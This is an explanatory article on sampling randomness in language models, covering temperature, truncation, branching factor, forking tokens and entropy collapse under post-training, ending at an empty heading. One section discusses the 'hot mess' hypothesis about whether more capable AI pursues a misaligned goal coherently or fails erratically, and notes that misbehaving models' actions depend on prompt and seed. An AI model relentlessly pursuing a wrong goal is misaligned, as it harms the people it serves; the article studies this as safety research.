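# Sampling randomness and output variance in language models as capability grows

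## What is random when a language model answers?

Sampling randomness is the variation in a language model's output that comes from picking each piece of text by a random draw. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and software then draws one according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get different answers. A chatbot's answers often differ only in wording, but an agent, a model that uses tools and runs commands to carry out a task, can take different actions.

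Engineers care about this variation because they want systems that work every time. Since 2023 it has also been part of a dispute in AI safety over whether more intelligent systems pursue goals more consistently or less.

### From scores to a word

The pieces are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, explains how the model scores them. The network condenses all the text so far, including the instructions, the request and any answer already written, into one list of numbers. It then compares that list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the token's raw score, or logit.

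Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which is set outside the network. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

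The software then draws the next token at random. Aboulalaâ pictures a line of length one, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. A dart lands on the line at random, and the token whose piece it hits is the next token of the answer. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer input, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

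With the same input, network and numerical conditions, a standard language model computes the same logits each time. Randomness enters afterwards, when a token is drawn from the probabilities those logits define. Hydari and Iqbal stress this because people often mistakenly imagine the network itself following random paths of thought.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The sampler then draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1. It picks the first token if the number is below 0.665, the second if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and the third otherwise. A draw of 0.70 therefore picks the second token, even though the first is more likely. About one draw in three picks a token other than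 the most likely one.

At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles every logit, to 4, 2 and 0, which also doubles the gaps between them. The most likely token's probability rises to 0.867, so the same random draw of 0.70 now picks the first token. At temperature 2, the gaps are half their original size and the three probabilities are closer together.

| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 | Entropy (nats) | Effective choices |
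|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 | 2.77 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is defined as H = −Σ p_i ln p_i and measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. At temperature 1 the three terms are 0.271, 0.345 and 0.217, which sum to 0.83 nats. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and for three tokens it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10, when all are equally likely. Raising the temperature raises entropy unless the logits are all equal.

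An entropy of 0.83 nats is easier to interpret if we take its exponential, which is 2.30. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, treat this kind of number as the number of faces on a fair die, so a draw from these three unequally likely tokens is as uncertain as a roll of a die with 2.3 faces. They average the entropy over all the tokens of an answer and call the exponential of that average the branching factor, because writing an answer resembles walking down a tree that forks at every token.

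The effective number of continuations multiplies with each step. Ten steps in a row like the example would give about 4,100 effective continuations at temperature 1 and about 80 at temperature 0.5. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of possible strings. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences only 20 tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a decent model gives them almost no probability.

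### Why not always take the likeliest token?

Greedy decoding skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest probability at every step. People loosely call this temperature zero, although the formula divides by the temperature T and is undefined at zero. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, so software decodes greedily when the temperature setting is zero.

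Always favoring high-probability text can make a language model repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model of that year, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable whole passage. The model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found a feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase makes it more likely to come up again. GPT-2 is very small by present standards, but this repetition explains why sampling became the normal way to generate text.

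Aboulalaâ gives a reason that does not depend on any particular model. Training fits the probabilities to a body of text, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical, not that it is correct. If a certain word follows in 45% of similar contexts, a system must write it 45% of the time, not every time, to reproduce the language. The greedy path, which always takes the most likely token, is also rare under sampling. In the three-token example, the chance of drawing the most likely token ten times in a row is 0.665^10, or about 1.7%. No other sequence of ten is more likely, but about 98 runs in 100 will include at least one other token.

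When Holtzman and colleagues drew from the full list of tokens for the unicorn story, the text became nonsense about cattle and lunch. They blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together have a noticeable probability. Aboulalaâ supposes a tail with 3% of the probability. Over 500 tokens, the draw would land in it about 15 times, and everything written after each odd token would build on it.

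Truncation remedies this by removing the tail before the draw and rescaling what remains. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the third token of the example disappears, and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. But a fixed k fits some contexts badly. There is hardly more than one sensible token after "The capital of France is", while there may be hundreds after "The story begins with". Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, varies the number by keeping the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens add up to 0.910, so top-p drops the third. At temperature 2, the first two add up to only 0.813, so all three stay. Software usually applies the temperature first, so changing it can change how many tokens top-p keeps.

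### Seeds, and settings that users no longer have

When a language model samples a token, the computer makes the random choice with a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, input and logits, the sampled answer is the same word for word. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, gives both the same seed and checks that their sampled texts match.

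In its documentation for earlier Claude models, Anthropic gave 1.0 as the default temperature and warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.0. One cause, Hydari and Iqbal explain, is that servers process many customers' requests together. The batch size can change how the hardware rounds its sums, and when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference is enough to change which one ranks higher.

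Customers can no longer choose the temperature for some recent models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped support for temperature, top-p and top-k. According to LiteLLM, a software tool for the same purpose, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted a similar error message, which states that only a temperature of 1 is available. Users of such models get the sampling settings chosen by the model's developer, and outside researchers who want to vary the temperature have to use other models.

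### Base models, post-training and reasoning

Temperature acts on the logits a model produces, which depend on its training, and training comes in stages. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. Given a question, it may add an answer or more questions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent, using example instructions, people's preferences between answers, or tasks with results that a computer can check. For example, Meta's Llama-2-13B is a base model, and Llama-2-13B-Chat is its post-trained version.

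Two models at the same temperature may differ greatly in randomness. Suppose post-training doubled the logits in the example from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 0. The new model at temperature 1 would then behave exactly like the old one at temperature 0.5. A researcher comparing how random the models are therefore has to measure their entropy.

Reasoning models go through a further kind of post-training. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes them as models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that uses rewards, to think in long chains of thought before answering. The software samples the chain token by token, like any other text, so a reasoning model may go through thousands of draws before it writes the first word that the user sees. Hydari and Iqbal caution that when two runs reason along different lines, this need not indicate a hidden mechanism for choosing between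 lines of thought, because ordinary sampling over a long text is enough to produce the difference.

### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. Behavior is coherent in this sense if a single goal describes it well, or if the entity acts as if it were maximizing a utility function, which ranks all outcomes numerically. A common fear about advanced AI is that a superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly and disastrously, which assumes that great intelligence brings singleness of purpose. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this assumption, partly because humans are the most intelligent animals and yet very inconsistent, and partly because serving one fixed goal is a severe constraint that should get harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.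 A small survey of colleagues' judgments was consistent with the proposal. On this view, accidents caused by advanced AI would probably resemble industrial accidents more than the deliberate pursuit of a harmful goal.

Sampling is an obvious candidate for the mechanism behind unpredictable failures. Sohl-Dickstein observed that when language models misbehave, what they do depends on small details of the prompt, the sampling technique and the random seed. In a footnote to the essay, Sohl-Dickstein hypothesizes that a superintelligent system's failures will come mostly from variance, meaning unpredictable scatter, and less from bias, meaning a steady pull in a wrong direction. Experimenters can measure this scatter by holding the model and the task fixed, changing the seed and counting how often the result changes. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, based their 2026 study on repeated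 runs of this kind and report that a second attempt often repairs a failure.

The softmax formula has no term for intelligence. Temperature is a setting, and the random draw works the same way for a weak model as for a strong one. If sampling makes more capable models more erratic, it must do so indirectly. Their logits might be flatter, they might write longer chains of thought that involve more draws, or they might take on tasks in which one odd token does more damage. Each of these can be checked. It is also quite possible that capability has the opposite effect, making the logits so lopsided that the random draw hardly matters.

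Measurements can show whether the variance between runs grows as models become more capable, but they can't show by themselves whether such growth would mean that the models lack a stable goal. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, mentions a broken model that returns the same answer to every input. Its runs never vary, but nobody would say it has a purpose. Runs can also vary when the goal is stable. An agent told to buy the cheapest ticket might search the airlines in a different order on every run, word its notes differently each time, and still buy the same ticket.

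## How do random token choices turn into different answers?

A language model can word the same answer in countless ways, and a single draw can also switch it to a different answer. The randomness of the tokens and the variation in the answers are therefore separate quantities. The branching factor measures only the randomness of the tokens. For a text of N tokens it is

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole output, meaning the uncertainty about which complete text the model will write. H equals the sum of the expected entropies at each token, so H / N is the average entropy per token. The effective number of complete texts is exp(H), or B^N.

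Suppose the branching factor is 1.2 over a response of 500 tokens. This value is realistic, since Yang and colleagues measured 1.23 for two DeepSeek reasoning models on science and mathematics questions. H is then 500 × ln 1.2, or about 91 nats, which corresponds to about 4 × 10^39 effective texts. All of them may still give the same final answer if they differ only in phrasing or in the order of the steps.

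If a 1,000-token response contains one 50/50 choice and every other token is certain, H is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the branching factor is about 1.0007. Only two texts are possible, but if that one choice decides the answer, about half of all runs will give one answer and the rest will give the other.

Because the answer can be read off the text, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(answer) + H(text, given the answer)

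In the first example all 91 nats are in the second part, and in the second example all 0.69 nats are in the first. The branching factor depends only on the sum of the two parts. A low branching factor limits how much the answers can vary, since H(answer) can't be larger than H(text). But this limit is rarely useful, because one coin flip's worth of entropy is enough to change a yes to a no, and 91 nats is the entropy of about 131 coin flips.

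The branching factor is not a reliable measure even of how varied the wording is. Yang and colleagues compared it with Distinct-N, which measures how many different word sequences occur in a set of sampled texts. The two rose together, moved in opposite directions or showed no relation, depending on the model and the task.

### Grouping answers by meaning

To measure how much answers vary, researchers have to compare what the sampled texts mean, not how they are worded. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to a question, group the answers that have the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups to measure uncertainty.

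Ten sampled answers to a question about where a treaty was signed, each worded differently, have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when counted as strings. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning. If all ten name Paris, it is zero. If seven name Paris and three name Vienna, it is 0.61 nats, which corresponds to about 1.8 equally likely answers. An agent's runs could be grouped by final result, such as which ticket it bought.

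Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers, so another run would probably give a different one. This method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because the semantic entropy is then zero. High semantic entropy also doesn't mean that success varies between runs, since ten runs can give ten different wrong answers.

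### How one token carries forward

Each token the model draws becomes part of the text from which it computes all later probabilities, so an early choice can settle choices much later in the text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked who the British head of state is. If it first writes that the current year is 2021, it will name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it will name King Charles. In either case, hardly any uncertainty is left by the time it reaches the name.

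In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answer a question about an actress born on June 19, 1972, using greedy decoding. They then sampled many alternative continuations from each position in the answer. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At that token the greedy text named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and nearly all continuations from there ended with Mia Sara. The model was almost 100% confident in its answer when measured at the last token, although no answer had more than about 40% at the first. Greedy decoding removed the randomness, but it gave a different answer from the one that sampling from the start would most often have produced.

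The token that decides the answer can be a digit. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. For the first digit of the result, it gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%. With greedy decoding, it wrote 9.8.

Even a punctuation mark can change a model's answer. In a word problem about electricity use, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it did not. (The correct answer was 21.) *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes similar cases in a small Llama model solving grade-school math problems. When the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends", it left out the child whose birthday it was. When it wrote "invited" instead, it counted everyone. The experimenters got the second version by weakening the model's bias toward common tokens, and both versions used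 greedy decoding. But the unmodified model already ranked the better token second or third, so ordinary sampling could also have picked it. These cases were chosen as illustrations and do not show how common the effect is.

### Where in a text the choices are

A single branching factor for a whole text doesn't show where in the text the randomness occurs. A two-token text has a branching factor of 2 whether it has two equally likely options at each step or four equally likely options at the first step and only one at the second.

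Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the branching factor every five tokens and found that it usually falls as the text gets longer. It fell for exam questions, news articles and stories, and even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. It fell in both base and post-trained models, although post-trained models start much lower.

The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, doesn't imply that entropy declines from token to token, although *Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to support that claim. If a model always begins with the same word and then picks a number at random, entropy rises from the first token to the second. Yang, Li and Holtzman treat the decline as a tendency with exceptions, which fits the evidence better.

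To find the cause, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and post-trained models, though the result was unclear for one post-trained Qwen model, whose branching factor was so low that noise could distort the curve. They conclude that models narrow their own options by conditioning on what they have already written. The experiment only partly supports this, because the replacement text was gibberish as well as not written by the model, and either difference could explain the jump. Using a sensible opening by a human author instead would separate the two explanations.

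Another test put models in the role of an agent partway through a task and varied one message from the environment. In one scenario, a robot has to carry a fragile package through a corridor. The expected message reports that it has reached the corridor and the package is stable, while the unexpected one reports that a cart is blocking the way and the grip is unstable. Both unexpected messages and random characters raised the branching factor of the model's next step. The effect was largest in models with light post-training and sometimes almost absent in those with heavy post-training. An agent that keeps getting surprising results may therefore keep returning to a state with many open options, whereas a model writing an essay has fewer as it goes on. However, the experiment covered only one step and measured the spread of tokens rather than how often the agent chose a different action.

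### Finding the tokens that decide the answer

Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. To find such tokens, they go through a greedy answer position by position. At each position, they consider up to ten candidate tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sample 30 continuations from each. A second model extracts the final answers. They then track how the distribution of final answers changes along the text and use a statistical model to look for abrupt changes.

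They applied the method to seven tasks. The table shows how many answers contained at least one abrupt change, along with the mean survival, an estimate of the chance that a sampled answer finishes without drawing a token that would have shifted the outcome sharply.

| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
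| Math, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Math, free answer (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Survival can be low even if the risk at each token is small. If each of 150 tokens has a 1% chance of sending the text down a different path, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99^150, or about 22%. This may be why the coin-flip task has low survival but no abrupt changes, which concern only the path the model actually wrote.

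However, the survival numbers are probably too pessimistic. Bigelow and colleagues weight each sampled continuation by its probability, although likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. This counts probability twice and lets a few continuations dominate, so some of the apparent shifts may be noise. The model tested, GPT-3.5, is also old.

The method uses about a million tokens for each answer it analyzes. *Forking Fast* (2026) finds that the distribution of outcomes mostly changes smoothly, with few forking points, so neighboring positions can share their samples. Sharing them makes the analysis about four times as efficient without making it worse at finding forks.

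There is an exact link between individual tokens and variation in success. Let V_t be the probability that a run will end with a correct answer, given its first t tokens. At the start, V_0 is the model's success rate p on that question, and at the end V is either 1 or 0. Each draw moves V up or down, but the average movement is zero, because V before the draw is the average of its possible values after it. It follows that the variance in success is the sum of the expected squared movements:

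p(1 − p) = Σ_t E[(V_t − V_{t−1})²]

A 50/50 token choice that fully determines the answer moves V from 0.5 to 0 or 1. The squared change is 0.25, which is the entire variance when p is 0.5. A choice among twenty synonyms has high entropy but leaves V unchanged, so it adds no variance.

Using high entropy to find forks is therefore risky. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, as it worked on competition mathematics. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that steer an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", while the lowest-entropy tokens were often word endings or pieces of code and formulas.

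They then set separate temperatures for the two groups. Lowering the temperature for the high-entropy tokens reduced the scores much more than lowering it for the others, and raising it for the others could produce nonsense. So randomness at high-entropy tokens matters for overall performance, but not every such token necessarily decides an answer. A model may give similar probabilities to "thus" and "so", and "wait" can lead the model to correct an earlier mistake and then reach the same answer it would have reached anyway.

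*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests directly whether entropy shows where success is decided. The experimenters used four open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain of thought at line breaks and sampled 16 continuations from each cut to estimate V. They then compared methods for picking the ten positions that best captured the changes in V. Picking by entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks blindly. In one chain, six of the ten positions chosen by entropy lay in a stretch where V was already 1 and the outcome was therefore settled.

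It worked better to interrupt the model at each line break, ask for its final answer, and pick the positions where its answer probabilities changed most. In the same chain, these positions captured 3.6 times as much movement in V. The comparison covers whole steps between line breaks, so single high-entropy tokens could still be informative. But it is good evidence that uncertainty about the next words is a poor guide to uncertainty about the final answer.

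### Does resampling late make answers worse?

Yang, Li and Holtzman also claim that late random choices do harm. They took an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's answers to exam questions, kept the first 25 or 200 tokens, and had the model write a new continuation. They report that performance dropped sharply when they kept 200 tokens, and conclude that the model commits to a path and that later deviations from it cause more errors.

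If the set-up was that simple, this claim can't be true of single answers. The model writes any answer by sampling the first 200 tokens and then the rest. If we discard the rest and sample it again from the same model with the same settings, the new answer follows the same probability distribution as the original. In the notation above, the average of V_t over randomly sampled openings equals V_0 for every t. A given opening may raise or lower the chance of a correct answer, but average accuracy stays the same however late we make the cut.

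A real drop in average accuracy would need another cause. The sampling settings might have differed between the opening and the continuation, or the openings might have come mostly from runs that were going wrong. Yang and colleagues mention neither when they describe the procedure. The most likely explanation is the scoring method. *Let it Calm*, which shares an author with the earlier paper, repeats the experiment and reports majority-vote accuracy, in which the model writes several continuations and only the most common answer is scored.

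Late branching affects the accuracy of majority votes. Suppose one early fork determines the answer and leads to the right one 60% of the time. Fifteen independent runs will then have a correct majority about 79% of the time. If all fifteen share an opening that includes the fork, they all give the same answer, so the majority is correct only 60% of the time. Each single run is right 60% of the time in both cases.

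If the original experiment used the same scoring, it shows that the opening of a response determines much of the answer, and that branches that start later mostly make the same mistakes as each other. This agrees with the work on forking tokens. It is not evidence that sampling late tokens makes answers wrong that would otherwise have been right. Forcing a model to take an unlikely token late in a text might well have that effect, but forcing changes the token probabilities and resampling does not.

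In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), a model first writes one text greedily. The method then uses the model's confidence to choose positions in that text, samples several continuations from each position and takes a majority vote. Because a greedy opening is not a random sample of the model's openings, single continuations can be more or less accurate than ordinary runs. With the actress born in 1972, for example, the greedy text led almost every continuation to the wrong name.

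## Do larger size and post-training make outputs less random?

Training on real text penalizes a base model at every token by −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Larger models reach a lower loss, which is a reason to expect them to be less random, because the loss has two parts:

cross-entropy loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

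The entropy of the text is how unpredictable the next token would be even to a reader who knew the true probabilities. The divergence is the extra penalty for errors in the model's probabilities, and it is zero only if they match the true ones exactly. A larger model can reduce the divergence but not the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often tokens appear, so that tokens it rates at 30% appear 30% of the time. A calibrated model's average loss on real text equals the average loss its own probabilities imply, which is its average entropy. When its loss falls, its entropy falls too.

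Suppose a text contains two kinds of yes/no questions in equal numbers. The answer to one kind is yes 90% of the time, and the answer to the other kind is no 90% of the time. A small model that can't tell them apart assigns each answer a probability of 50%. It is calibrated, and its entropy and loss are both 0.69 nats. A larger model that can tell them apart assigns 90% to the more likely answer and 10% to the other, so its entropy and loss both fall to 0.33 nats. This is the entropy of the text, so no model can reach a lower loss. A model that assigned 99% to the more likely answer would be less random, with an entropy of 0.06 nats, but it would predict the text less well, with a loss of 0.47 nats.

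The argument doesn't determine what happens when a model writes its own text. Any model's expected loss on its own samples equals its entropy, calibrated or not, so a low loss on real text doesn't limit the entropy of the text it generates. The model is also working from different contexts, since it continues its own text instead of real text. A weak model may get stuck repeating a phrase, as GPT-2 did under beam search, which brings its entropy close to zero, or it may drift into strange text, where entropy tends to be high. A larger model may do less of both, and theory doesn't determine which effect is bigger.

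Yang and colleagues measured how much size matters in the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They calculated how much the branching factor (the effective number of next tokens) changed on average when they varied one of four things and kept the others fixed: the number of parameters, post-training, the model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. Post-training accounted for about 80% or more of the total effect on every task. Size had a smaller effect, which mattered most for exam questions and news articles. For stories, the change from Llama-2 to Llama-3 mattered more than size.

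This ranking uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether larger models were more or less random. Their measurements on science and mathematics exam questions do, at temperature 0.6 and with top-p at 0.9:

| Kind of model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Llama post-trained model | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama | 1.23 | 1.23 |

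The larger models are slightly less random in two of the three rows. Small differences in the branching factor compound, so over 500 tokens a branching factor of 1.35 gives about 3 million times as many effective texts as 1.31. Still, a ninefold increase in size changed the branching factor less than the choice of post-training did. Two sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general trend.

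### Base models and their post-trained versions

Yang and colleagues found that, at temperature 1, post-training usually divides the branching factor by 2 to 5. At the first few tokens of a response, it sometimes fell from about 12 plausible options to about 1.2. The reduction was largest for prompts made of random tokens, at about tenfold, and smallest for OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

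These ratios are more reliable than the branching factors themselves. A model whose vocabulary has longer tokens makes fewer choices per sentence, so branching factors from different model families aren't comparable, but a base model and its post-trained version share a vocabulary. The estimates also miss some rare continuations, so they are slightly too low for both versions.

The gap depends heavily on the sampling settings. In the table above, the 70-billion-parameter base model and its post-trained version are almost the same, at 1.31 and 1.28. Part of the reason is the lower temperature, which removes many of the base model's extra options. The prompts also contained five worked examples, which show a base model how to answer.

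Even for a single post-trained model, the format of the prompt makes a large difference to how varied the outputs are. Chat software wraps each request in a template that marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked post-trained models for a random news item 1,024 times, with and without the template. The headlines covered sports, health, politics and other topics without the template, but were overwhelmingly about science with it.

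Across five models and nine tasks, giving the model the bare instruction produced more varied output than using the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, removing the template roughly doubled the average distance in meaning between two responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 0.18 to 0.37. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", increased variety only a little. The gap appeared at every Qwen3 size tested. Entropy was lower with the template, especially early in the response.

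Yang and colleagues gave the post-trained models their official templates, so their ratios combine the effects of the training and of the template that triggers the trained behavior. The combined number is the relevant one for chatbot users. But a different prompt brings back many of the other continuations, so post-training has not deleted them.

Another of their experiments supports this. They had Llama-3-70B, a base model, write responses, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly, though more slowly on exam questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce assistant-like responses with little branching, and that post-training mainly steers it toward them with stock openings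 such as "Sure".

The style of those words may not be the only reason the outputs narrowed, because the small model inserted them exactly where the base model's next-word prediction was most uncertain. Inserting any single word there might have narrowed what followed. Inserting the base model's own most probable word at the same places would show how much the assistant style adds.

### Which stage of training does it?

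Post-training usually starts with supervised tuning, in which the model learns to predict example responses to instructions. The loss is still the cross-entropy used in pretraining, but the example responses vary less in format and tone than web pages do. They therefore have lower entropy, so even a perfectly calibrated model would become less random.

Preference optimization comes next. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. An older approach trains a separate model to predict people's preferences, then uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to make high-scoring responses more likely. Neither method rewards a model for matching the variety of human text.

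OLMo-2 is one of the few models whose developers released its intermediate versions, and Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of these versions on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more (25.6%) than supervised tuning did (14.9%).

The same paper also measured a separate public pipeline, from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. Supervised tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it to 2.17. A variant that repeats DPO with fresh comparisons of the model's latest responses preserved more variety. Both supervised tuning and preference optimization therefore reduce variety, but which reduces it more depends on the training recipe.

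Training on long chains of thought makes model outputs even less random. Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary post-trained Llama models on exam questions. They cut all responses to the same length because the branching factor tends to fall as a text gets longer. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every length, including the first few tokens.

### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

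Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can reduce entropy almost to zero, which is called entropy collapse. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Some versions also rescale these numbers. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

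The effect on entropy depends on how likely the token already was. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the logits directly, an update with step size η and advantage A raises the logit of the drawn token by ηA(1 − p) and lowers the logit of every other token j by ηAp_j. Applied to the three-token example with logits 2, 1 and 0, a step size of 0.5 and an advantage of 1 or −1, this gives:

| Update | Probabilities afterwards | Entropy (nats) |
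|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Reward the most likely token | 0.722, 0.199, 0.079 | 0.76 |
| Reward the least likely token | 0.571, 0.259, 0.170 | 0.97 |
| Penalize the most likely token | 0.603, 0.296, 0.101 | 0.90 |
| Penalize the least likely token | 0.735, 0.219, 0.045 | 0.70 |

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express the pattern as a covariance. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

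ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p_i, Δz_i)

where Δz_i is the change in token i's logit and the covariance weights each token by its probability. If the logits that rise belong mostly to tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For the second row of the table, the formula gives a change of −0.071 nats, and the exact change is −0.076. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains why entropy kept falling.

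The rises and falls in entropy don't cancel, even though the advantages in each group average zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, while training Qwen3-4B-Base. The model consistently gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Rewards therefore went mostly to text that was already likely, and the updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it.

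Rewarded paths then become more likely, so the model tries them more often and they receive more rewards, while other paths get fewer chances. A method that the model uses 5% of the time appears in about a third of all groups of eight answers, but at 1% it appears in only one group in thirteen. A correct method that never appears can't be rewarded, and it loses probability whenever a competing path gains. As the model improves, it also gives fewer wrong answers, so there are fewer penalties that could push entropy back up.

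Some of the choices lost along with entropy are useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), a study of the same kind of training, found that self-checks and rarely tried solutions tend to occur where entropy is high. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the concern that a model with less entropy stops exploring alternatives.

Narrowing can also spread from one context to another. A token's logit depends on how closely the token's vector matches the vector for the current text. Tomihari (2026) found in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* that the vectors for different texts point in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 would mean the same direction). An update that moves a rewarded token's vector toward the vector for one context therefore raises that token's logit in many others.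 This is only one part of an update's effect on the network, and Tomihari argues that effective learning relies on the other part, which depends more on the particular context.

Entropy collapses quickly. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families without measures to preserve entropy. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

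Cui and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the relation between performance R and entropy H:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. Since e^H is the effective number of next tokens, performance rises linearly as that number falls. The number reaches its minimum of 1 at H = 0, so the formula predicts a performance ceiling of b − a. On this view, performance gains come from lost entropy, and learning stops when entropy reaches zero. If a model starts at 0.3 nats and loses 73% of that, the formula puts it 76% of the way from its starting performance to the ceiling.

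### How clipping changes entropy

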